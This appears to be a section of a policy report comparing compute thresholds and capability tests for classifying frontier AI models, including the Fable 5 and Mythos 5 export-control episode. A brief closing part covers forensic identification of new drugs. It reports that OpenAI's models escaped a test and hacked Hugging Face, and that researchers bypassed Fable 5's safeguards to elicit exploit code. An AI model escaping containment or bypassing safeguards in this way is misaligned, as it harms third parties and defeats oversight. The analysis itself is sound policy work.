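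Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer uses 10,000 H200 chips, each with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the run takes about 70 days. The hardware formula then gives 10,000 × 6.05 million seconds × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4, which is also 2.4 × 10²⁵.

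For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the design formula should count only the parameters used. If the model in the example had 1.6 trillion parameters but used 200 billion for each token, its training compute would still be 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone who knew only the total number of parameters would get 1.9 × 10²⁶, eight times too much.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, complicates the count further. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 10 trillion tokens of attempts would add 4 × 10²⁴ operations to the example before the model learned anything from them. California's total includes this work. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that it covers the original run and any later fine-tuning,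 reinforcement learning or other material modification. (Whether a derived model also inherits the compute of a model whose outputs it learned from is a separate question.)

### The lines in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, providers of such models have had to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

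California's threshold is ten times higher. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers a developer once it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

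The model in the worked example would therefore be covered in Europe but not in California or New York. California's threshold is part of a definition, so a developer can't avoid coverage by arguing that a model above it is harmless, whereas a provider in Europe can make that argument.

### Contesting the EU presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU compute threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception and does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

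A provider might argue, for example, that a training experiment went badly and left its model much weaker than its compute suggests. The provider would need test results to prove this. Because of the presumption, the Commission does not have to test every large model, but a dispute over one of them would still depend on an evaluation.

The Commission can also designate a model as presenting systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users or its level of autonomy. The provider must wait at least six months after the designation to ask for a reassessment, and the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The article's wording gives this right to providers whose models the Commission has designated, and it is unclear whether a provider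 that failed to rebut the compute presumption can use it too.

The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. It had apparently not published one by early December 2026. Until it does, customers and other governments have to take a provider's word for a model's status or estimate its compute themselves.

### How a fixed line loses its meaning

The most capable AI models may not exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that, and that outside estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

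If California's definition counts only a model's own training, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones. The smaller models may well be above the EU's threshold, but Kaplan gives no figure for each model.

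The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated how fast this efficiency grows. Their figure is about sixfold a year, somewhat higher than earlier estimates. If a given level of ability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it takes

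*C* / 6*ᵗ*.

An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. The compute required would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. To keep covering the same ability, a legislature would have to lower its threshold 36-fold over two years.

Progress used to be slower, at least in the one task with a long record. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a threshold would have had to fall only about threefold in two years. The sixfold estimate is an average across many abilities, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill such as hacking could fall faster or more slowly.

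Meanwhile, cheaper chips and larger budgets lead other models to exceed the threshold. Orrick warns that SB 53 could cover many more developers as a result. If drafters meant a fixed threshold to mark a fixed level of danger, it can therefore produce both more false positives and more false negatives.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) ties systemic risk to the most advanced models at any given time, or others with an equivalent impact. A compute threshold meant to capture the most advanced models might need to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to capture models that pose a particular danger must fall as training becomes more efficient, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

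The EU can change its compute threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to reflect better algorithms or hardware. California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on the definition by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, but only the legislature can adopt them. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly. The department will report annually, and if Ho and colleagues are right, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a sixth of its previous level between reports.

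California's legislators foresaw part of the problem, writing in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

### Would a different number do better?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories base common limits on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR who considers pretraining loss a much better measure than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain a large part of the recent acceleration. A more efficient method lowers the loss with the same compute, so a loss limit would capture improvements that a compute limit misses.

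Pretraining loss doesn't reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. Test conditions differed somewhat, so small gaps may mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large.

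These comparisons are weaker evidence against the existing legal thresholds, which also count compute spent on reinforcement learning, but they show why legislators should not go back to counting pretraining alone. Leading scores on another index, from the research group Epoch AI, have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that this roughly coincides with a growing focus on reinforcement learning. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. Nvidia's H20 chip was an earlier example of a product designed to stay under a limit whose formula measured only one thing.

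### Who can check the figure

The developer has the training logs and can count the operations exactly. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company knows how many were used and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the number of operations. In the worked example, 10,000 chips running for 70 days at full theoretical speed could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations with 16-bit numbers. The cloud company could therefore confirm that the run stayed below 10²⁶ without seeing the model.

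The same chips run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which raises the upper limit to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above California's threshold. The US chip formula adjusts for bit length, but SB 53 counts operations of any length equally, so the cloud company would need to know which bit length the developer used. It also can't see whether the developer trained part of the model elsewhere.

A company with a great deal of compute could hide a training run most easily. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H200-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost $140 million, less than 2 per cent of the quarter's spending. An auditor would have to account for nearly everything the company's chips did to be sure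 that no such run had taken place.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload with its chip-hours, purpose and user, and that auditors check the log. Their aim is to verify a slowdown in AI research, but the same log could support a company's declaration of how much compute it used to train a model. They consider their basic method too easy to cheat and argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. An error of that size would affect the classification only of models very close to the threshold.

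Outsiders without access estimate training compute much less accurately. Before Kaplan's article, Vladimir Nesov estimated in a reply to backslashN that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, partly by working back from the price of using them. After the article, he lowered his estimate of the number of parameters in use at once from 650 billion to about 450 billion, and of the training tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. With these changes, the design formula gives about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below California's threshold, while his earlier estimate was well above it.

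The EU requires providers to document the compute they used, and the European Commission can demand the documents. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that nothing in California requires laboratories to undergo an audit. The state has created a voluntary scheme for accredited auditors, and a mandatory register of AI auditors will start in 2029. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures such as how it divides its compute. The arrangement is voluntary, so the company could end it.

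### Compute as a first screen

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept all of this and still argue that compute only has to identify the models worth testing, as risk profiling identifies the shipments worth opening. The tests would then determine which models belong to the controlled class. As at the border, screening first also means that a smaller share of alarms are false. Training compute is also still some evidence of a model's ability. Nesov estimates that if Anthropic's larger Fable model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods have since improved threefold, matching it would still take about 10²⁶ operations.

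The best defence of the thresholds is that they screen models for further testing, but this implies a lower threshold than the American ones. Leaving a dangerous model unexamined is worse than making a developer pay to test a harmless one. The threshold therefore needs a margin for progress that reduces the compute needed for a dangerous ability before the next revision. If that ability takes 10²⁶ operations today and legislators revise the threshold once a year, they would have to set it at about 1.7 × 10²⁵ to catch models with that ability throughout the year. That is close to the EU's figure. A lower threshold also means more models to test, so it works only if there are enough competent evaluators.

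A compute threshold also needs a second route for classifying models that fall below it. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models on other grounds. Incidents can provide another route, because they reveal what a model can do regardless of its training compute. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed.

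California may soon rely less on the compute threshold. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. A week later, the state released recommendations for baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Kaplan would combine tests of finished models with measures of whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI.

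## Classifying AI models by tested capability

People who want to restrict AI models worry about what the models can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software or guiding someone through making a pathogen. They care about training compute only because it tends to rise with these abilities, and more efficient training is weakening that correlation. Supporters of capability categories conclude that a treaty meant to control models that can hack should define the controlled class by hacking ability, and that someone should test models for it.

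A test also works when nobody knows how a model was trained. An inspector who finds an unlabelled model on a server can't count the operations used to train it but can run it. De Mooy points out that work after the main training run that uses little compute can change what a model does without taking it over a compute threshold. Testing the finished model could detect the change. A capability category also leaves out large models that are harmless, and it identifies what developers need to guard against, since a model that can hack needs different safeguards from one that can help make a pathogen.

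The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for classifying AI models by what they can do, because it defines a toxic chemical by its effect on living things. Its schedules can describe chemicals by structure instead because chemists know a good deal about which structures are poisonous, but a model's capabilities can't be inferred from its weights in the same way.

### From a threat to a decision

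Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and which part of the work those people can't do without AI. From this they derive a threshold, the level of ability at which a model could do that part. They then test the model on tasks that stand in for the real ones, eliciting as much of its ability as they can. The result might be the share of tasks the model completes. Someone with authority then compares the result with the threshold and decides whether the model falls within the controlled class.

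OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes one such decision. The company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model could reach Critical for hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on two web browsers, Chromium and Firefox. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself "under the conditions tested". OpenAI classified it as below Critical. It still released the model in phases, partly because benchmark thresholds can't cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

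The tests here used two browsers to represent "many" systems, and a team with more time or better tools might have got further with the same model. A treaty entry would therefore have to specify the tests and how much effort to put into them, or name someone to decide both.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, created a class of AI models defined by hacking ability. It gave three cabinet members 60 days to build a "classified benchmarking process" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The three were the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the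 agency that protects civilian networks. They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department's standards institute.

The order gives the final decision to the NSA director, who must consult several other officials, but its wording is not entirely clear about what the director decides. The phrase "such a determination" follows a sentence about setting the threshold, so it may refer only to setting the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to include deciding whether each model meets the threshold, which is probably how the process works in practice.

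The three officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to ask whether a model still under development is covered. This resembles asking for a classification ruling, but the order sets no deadline for the answer, provides no appeal, and creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The release to partners may come before any public release. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

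Unlike a chemical schedule, the order also encourages some organizations to use the models it covers. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence, as it had told Nvidia about the H20. The requirement covered access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both products off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

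*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The department withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The department controlled the models individually, without deciding that they belonged to a controlled class. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department's letter to one company named the two models, and that the control-list entry that would have covered model weights was no longer available. The threshold for covered frontier models wasn't due until August. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that once officials know which technical parameters worry them, they could define a class by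 publishing an entry in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer would then know the threshold.

It was also unclear whether the department could control access at all. Since 2009 it had advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

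### What is known of the technical grounds

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the grounds look weak. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The company later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had then identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

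Anthropic gave the same work to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested on the exploit reproduced it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The government has given much less detail. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said such assessments are done by another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed it. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, says the bypass unlocked the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including the ability to find previously unknown flaws. Anthropic maintains that the flaws it saw demonstrated were minor and already known.

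Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the reported behaviour was not unusual. It is weaker evidence about the government's fear that hostile users might bypass the safeguards and gain access to the underlying model's full capabilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. The two sides therefore disagreed almost entirely about the safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability.

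A capability category would have to specify whether models are tested with their safeguards on or off. If the safeguards are off, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must have the same status, and no improvement to Fable 5's filters could take it out of the class. If they are on, a single bypass could put a model in the class overnight. In June the government seems to have considered the safeguards and the users together. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, then withdrew the controls, although the underlying model was presumably as capable as before. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as basing the decision on the risks the models "now" presented.

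Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily someone could find it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. But as weaker models improve, a bypass that counts as serious this year could count as minor next year, even if it is just as harmful.

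### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the norm. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official denied anyone had given permission, saying none was required.

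"Mythos-like" is a similarity test, much like the one in the US analogue law, but with a named model in place of a named drug. OpenAI's results give some support for applying the label to GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, the model was competitive with an earlier Mythos model while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI could still correctly place GPT-5.6 Sol below its own Critical threshold, since the government was comparing the model with Mythos rather than with that threshold.

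### A class with a secret boundary

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. The order classifies the benchmark, and *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The framework itself is unclassified, but the administration decided not to publish it. An official said that the details being unclassified didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Only participating companies would get them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers.

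Some of the scope of Trump's AI framework has leaked. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that developers can submit closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service, and that the framework does not restrict open models after release. An open model could therefore have the same hacking ability as a covered model and still face no restriction under the framework after release.

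There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A published set of hacking tasks would show attackers what the NSA considers most useful, and developers could train a model to fail those tasks. A secret threshold would also prevent developers from doing what Nvidia did with the H20 chip, which it designed to fall just below a published threshold. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She notes that the government has long published export thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She wants officials to do the same for AI by announcing which kinds of hacking ability lead to a review and keeping the tests secret. This would address most of the security concerns, although a developer could still aim for just below the published level.

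If the threshold is secret, a developer cannot classify its own model, because it has nothing to compare its test results with. It can ask the government, but the staff who would have to act on the answer may not be allowed to know the reasons for it. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a commentator who points out that most people at the laboratories have no security clearance.

The Federation of American Scientists is concerned instead that no outsider can catch a mistake, because on its reading the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models by it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments and leave the final decision to the agencies. These centres have secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money, though involving them would take time. De Mooy would also limit the review period and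 let the developer release the model when that period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why.

Other critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after June no developer could safely refuse a request. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use unpublished criteria to favour a friendly company. Kessler's testimony to the committee supports the argument about refusal. He said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's path.

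The threshold would be even harder to keep secret in a treaty, because every member would need to know it to apply it. In August, it was unclear whether even close US allies would get early access to covered models, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### Designation in the European Union

The EU's published criteria are loose. The AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, places a model in the systemic-risk class if suitable tools, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities". A model above the compute threshold is only presumed to have them. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

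When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output, such as text. It also lists benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach, which is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model. Many of these criteria concern how developers built the model or how many people use it, and only some concern what it can do. The annex gives the criteria no weights, and the European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the provision, calls for an overall assessment.

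Two competent officials could read the same file and disagree, as they could about whether two drugs are "substantially similar". But a provider can see what the Commission has to consider, argue about each criterion, and challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The American class is narrower, since it concerns only hacking, and its threshold may well be more exact. But outsiders can't check the threshold or how officials apply it.

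Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to gather its own evidence by demanding access to a model for evaluation, and to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). More detailed criteria may take a while, because in February the Commission moved them down its list of priorities for the year, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026).

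### When the tests can't rule it out

Developers had to decide what to do about an uncertain test result before governments did. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, without having established that the model had this capability. The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and filters that block dangerous answers about such weapons.

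OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's threshold for rating a system High was that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this threshold, but it treated the system as High and switched on the safeguards for that level.

Both companies treated the model as inside the class until someone showed otherwise. The US presumption that a foundry's advanced chips are controlled works the same way. In a criminal court, by contrast, prosecutors must prove that a substance is controlled.

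The choice of rule can decide the outcome on identical evidence. Suppose a model belongs to the class if it can complete a certain attack in at least one attempt out of ten, and it fails 20 times in a row. A model with a success rate of *p* fails *n* independent attempts with probability

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

A model exactly at the threshold would fail all 20 attempts with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The criminal court's rule puts the model outside the class because nobody has seen it succeed, while the precautionary rule keeps it inside because a 12 per cent chance is too high to rule it out. Evaluators who wanted that chance below 5 per cent would need 29 failures in a row. If the threshold were one success in a hundred, they would need 299. More attempts don't help if the elicitation is poor, because a capable model that is poorly prompted can also fail 299 times.

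Precaution reduces false negatives but produces more false positives, so whether it is sensible depends on what happens to a model placed in the class. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep selling their products with extra filters, so a false positive mostly meant some expense and some refused questions. In June 2026, every customer lost two products as a result, which calls for better evidence than a failure to rule out a capability.

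The rule also needs a simple way to clear items that are obviously harmless. Under certain conditions, a foundry can clear a small chip by counting its transistors. Without a similar test for AI models, every developer of a small model would have to prove that their model can't hack. Exempting models below a low compute threshold could spare most of these developers from having to do so.

Thresholds that developers set for themselves have the same weakness that the Federation of American Scientists sees in the NSA's role, because one organisation writes the standard, applies it and can rewrite it. The companies also profit from releasing their models. In these two cases they decided against their immediate commercial interest, but a competitor with the same test results could have called its model safe without breaking any rules other than its own.

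## Can a substance be identified without a reference standard?

Chemists normally identify a drug by comparing it with a reference standard, but a drug that reached the market last month may not have a standard on sale yet. If chemists can't identify a drug without one, governments gain little by controlling a whole class of drugs and might as well wait to name each drug until its standard is on sale.

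### How a laboratory names a powder

A forensic chemist usually screens a suspected drug with a quick method, such as a colour test, and then has to confirm exactly which substance it is. All 21 laboratories that GAO visited or interviewed for its 2026 report use gas chromatography-mass spectrometry (GC-MS) to do this.

The gas chromatograph heats a little of the sample until it vaporises and passes the vapour through a long, thin tube called a column. Different substances take different times to come out, so a mixture of heroin, fentanyl and caffeine emerges one substance at a time. The time alone is weak evidence of a substance's identity, because unrelated substances can take the same time. As each substance leaves the column, the mass spectrometer breaks it into charged fragments. The pattern of these fragments, called a mass spectrum, is used to identify the substance.

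Software searches a library of stored spectra for the closest match. The chemist confirms the match by running a reference standard on the same instrument and checking that the retention time and spectrum both agree. A library spectrum can't replace this step entirely, because it usually comes from someone else's instrument, and retention times differ from one column to another. *Implementation of NPS Discovery* (Walton, Logan and Krotulski, 2026), a report on a US early-warning programme for new drugs, describes comparison with a known standard as a requirement for reliable results.

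### Isomers

GC-MS can't always tell para-fluorofentanyl from ortho-fluorofentanyl. Both have the formula C₂₂H₂₇FN₂O and differ only in the position of the fluorine atom on its ring. That position doesn't affect the mass of the molecule or of any fragment that contains the whole ring, so the two spectra look very similar. A more precise mass spectrometer doesn't help, because the masses are equal.

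The chromatograph may still separate two isomers if one passes through the column slightly faster. According to a review, *Emerging Novel Psychoactive Substances (2020–2025)* (2025), the choice of column now matters more than the mass spectrum for telling isomers apart. But the chemist needs a reference standard for each isomer to know which travel time belongs to which isomer. Researchers told GAO that they had spent three to four years on software that distinguishes isomers using ordinary GC-MS data. They expect it to take another three to five years before laboratories can use it widely.

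Whether the lack of a reference standard matters depends on the entry. A test may leave the chemist with several structures that would all explain the data. The chemist must narrow these to one to name the substance, but can place it in a class by showing that every remaining structure fits. For fluorofentanyl, the remaining structures might be the ortho, meta and para forms, which differ only in the position of the fluorine on one of the molecule's rings. If the entry covers all three, the chemist doesn't need to determine which one is present.

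This shortcut can fail when the class has exceptions, such as the five fentanyl analogues that US law puts in Schedule II. An isomer of one of those five that fitted the class definition would be in Schedule I, so a chemist who could not tell the two apart could not say which schedule applied. GAO notes that such differences can affect the charges and the penalty. Isomers can also differ in potency, which matters to public health officials even when their legal status is the same.

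Laboratories sometimes misidentify isomers. *Drug-Checking and Monitoring New Psychoactive Substances* (Pereira, Família and colleagues, 2025) describes a sample that several laboratories tested in an EU-funded project. Some suspected U-48800 and others U-51754, two opioids that differ only in the position of chlorine atoms on a ring. The sample's mass spectrum matched the library entries for both. The UN's 1961 narcotics convention listed neither at the time, so the disagreement made no difference under that treaty. In a country that had listed only one, the identification could have determined whether the owner had broken the law.

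### New drugs and late standards

By August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 new psychoactive substances to the UN's drugs and crime office (UNODC, 2026). These are drugs that the UN conventions did not control when the drugs first appeared. The EU's drugs agency recorded 50 new ones in Europe in 2025 and now monitors 1,050 (EUDA, 2026).

The yearly counts of newly reported substances keep rising after the year ends. The review of GC-MS methods, published in December 2025, puts the number of substances that countries first reported in 2024 at 101. Half a year later, UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* raised that figure to 118, out of 755 new psychoactive substances on the market in 2024. Late reports probably account for most of the difference, which suggests that some drugs circulate for a year or more before anyone counts them.

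A new drug can fade from the market before laboratories have a test ready for it. UNODC estimates that a new psychoactive substance stays on a national market for less than two years on average. In the United States, a new synthetic opioid may be common for only three to six months, according to forensic scientists writing for NIJ, the Justice Department's research agency. They describe six to nine months as a very short time to develop and validate a test and start using it in casework.

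Waiting for a standard can take up a few months of that time. According to another review, *Detection of drugs of abuse*, the supplier has to confirm the structure, measure the purity, check that the material is uniform and find out how long it keeps. Safe handling and legal controls further slow the delivery of standards for nitazenes, a family of very potent opioids. A class entry can add to the delay, because a new fentanyl analogue that fits the US definition is in Schedule I as soon as somebody makes it. A supplier therefore needs the special registration to produce the standard that would help police recognise it.

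Well-funded laboratories can reduce the gap. According to Walton and colleagues, the Center for Forensic Science Research and Education, the US non-profit that runs the early-warning programme, added 113 standards to its database in 2023 and 2024, exceeding its target of 50 to 100.

### What GAO found in the laboratories

Most laboratories have far less money for standards. Almost half of the 15 state and local laboratories GAO spoke to had trouble getting them. Only a few US companies sell standards, and some laboratories had to choose which standards to buy because they could not afford them all. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid Cayman Chemical to give approved laboratories a free kit of standards for fentanyl analogues and other new drugs, but that contract expired in September 2024 and the agency had not renewed it.

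State and local laboratories complained most often about shortages of staff and money, and some federal laboratories were short of staff too. One customs laboratory wanted four chemists so that it could run two shifts, since two people have to be present when anyone opens a narcotics sample. The federal hiring freeze of January 2025 kept it from hiring the fourth. A county laboratory said it had no time to test samples from cases that the county wasn't going to prosecute, so a new drug that turned up only in those cases would go unidentified there.

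New methods also take time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a rapid form of mass spectrometry for street drugs in about four months, then needed another year to validate it, or show that it works reliably for its purpose. This was a new use for an instrument, so 16 months is not the usual delay for each new drug. By contrast, the US Postal Inspection Service took several days to write a GC-MS method that separates carfentanil from a plastics additive found in street drugs.

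DEA officials told GAO that it is generally faster to update a method for a new analogue of a known drug than to develop one for an entirely new chemical. This favours class entries, because the drugs they cover are close relatives of drugs laboratories already know. But scientists writing for NIJ describe a drawback of controlling a whole class. Laboratories had become expert at recognising fentanyl analogues by their similar spectra. After the DEA controlled the class in 2018, those analogues faded from the market and opioids with unrelated structures replaced them, so laboratories had to develop new methods.

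To spare other laboratories some of this work, the DEA has offered a shared GC-MS method since December 2024 that separates and identifies more than 300 substances in 15 minutes. Of the 18 laboratories outside the DEA that gave GAO a view on it, nine had not heard of it, six were not interested and three were interested. Some that turned it down said it would require too many changes to how they worked. A treaty body should expect at least as much difficulty in getting laboratories in different countries to adopt a common method.

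Even a drug that a chemist has detected may not appear in the records. The United States has no national standard for what a report on seized drugs must include, and chemists in some areas leave out substances that federal law doesn't control. OSAC's *Standard Practice for Reporting Results of the Analysis of Seized Drugs* (2026) was still a proposed standard in May 2026.

### Working out the structure

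It must be possible to identify a substance without a reference standard, because the first authenticated sample of any substance has to be identified without an earlier one to compare it with. Doing so takes better equipment and more expertise than a routine comparison.

The main tool is nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy. The instrument holds the sample in a strong magnetic field and sends radio waves through it. Hydrogen and carbon atoms respond at frequencies that depend on the atoms around them, so a chemist can work out which atoms are connected. Pereira and colleagues used NMR to settle the dispute about the two opioids. They found a signal linking a hydrogen atom on the ring to a particular carbon atom outside it. In U-51754, those two atoms are four bonds apart, too far for the signal to appear, so the sample was U-48800.

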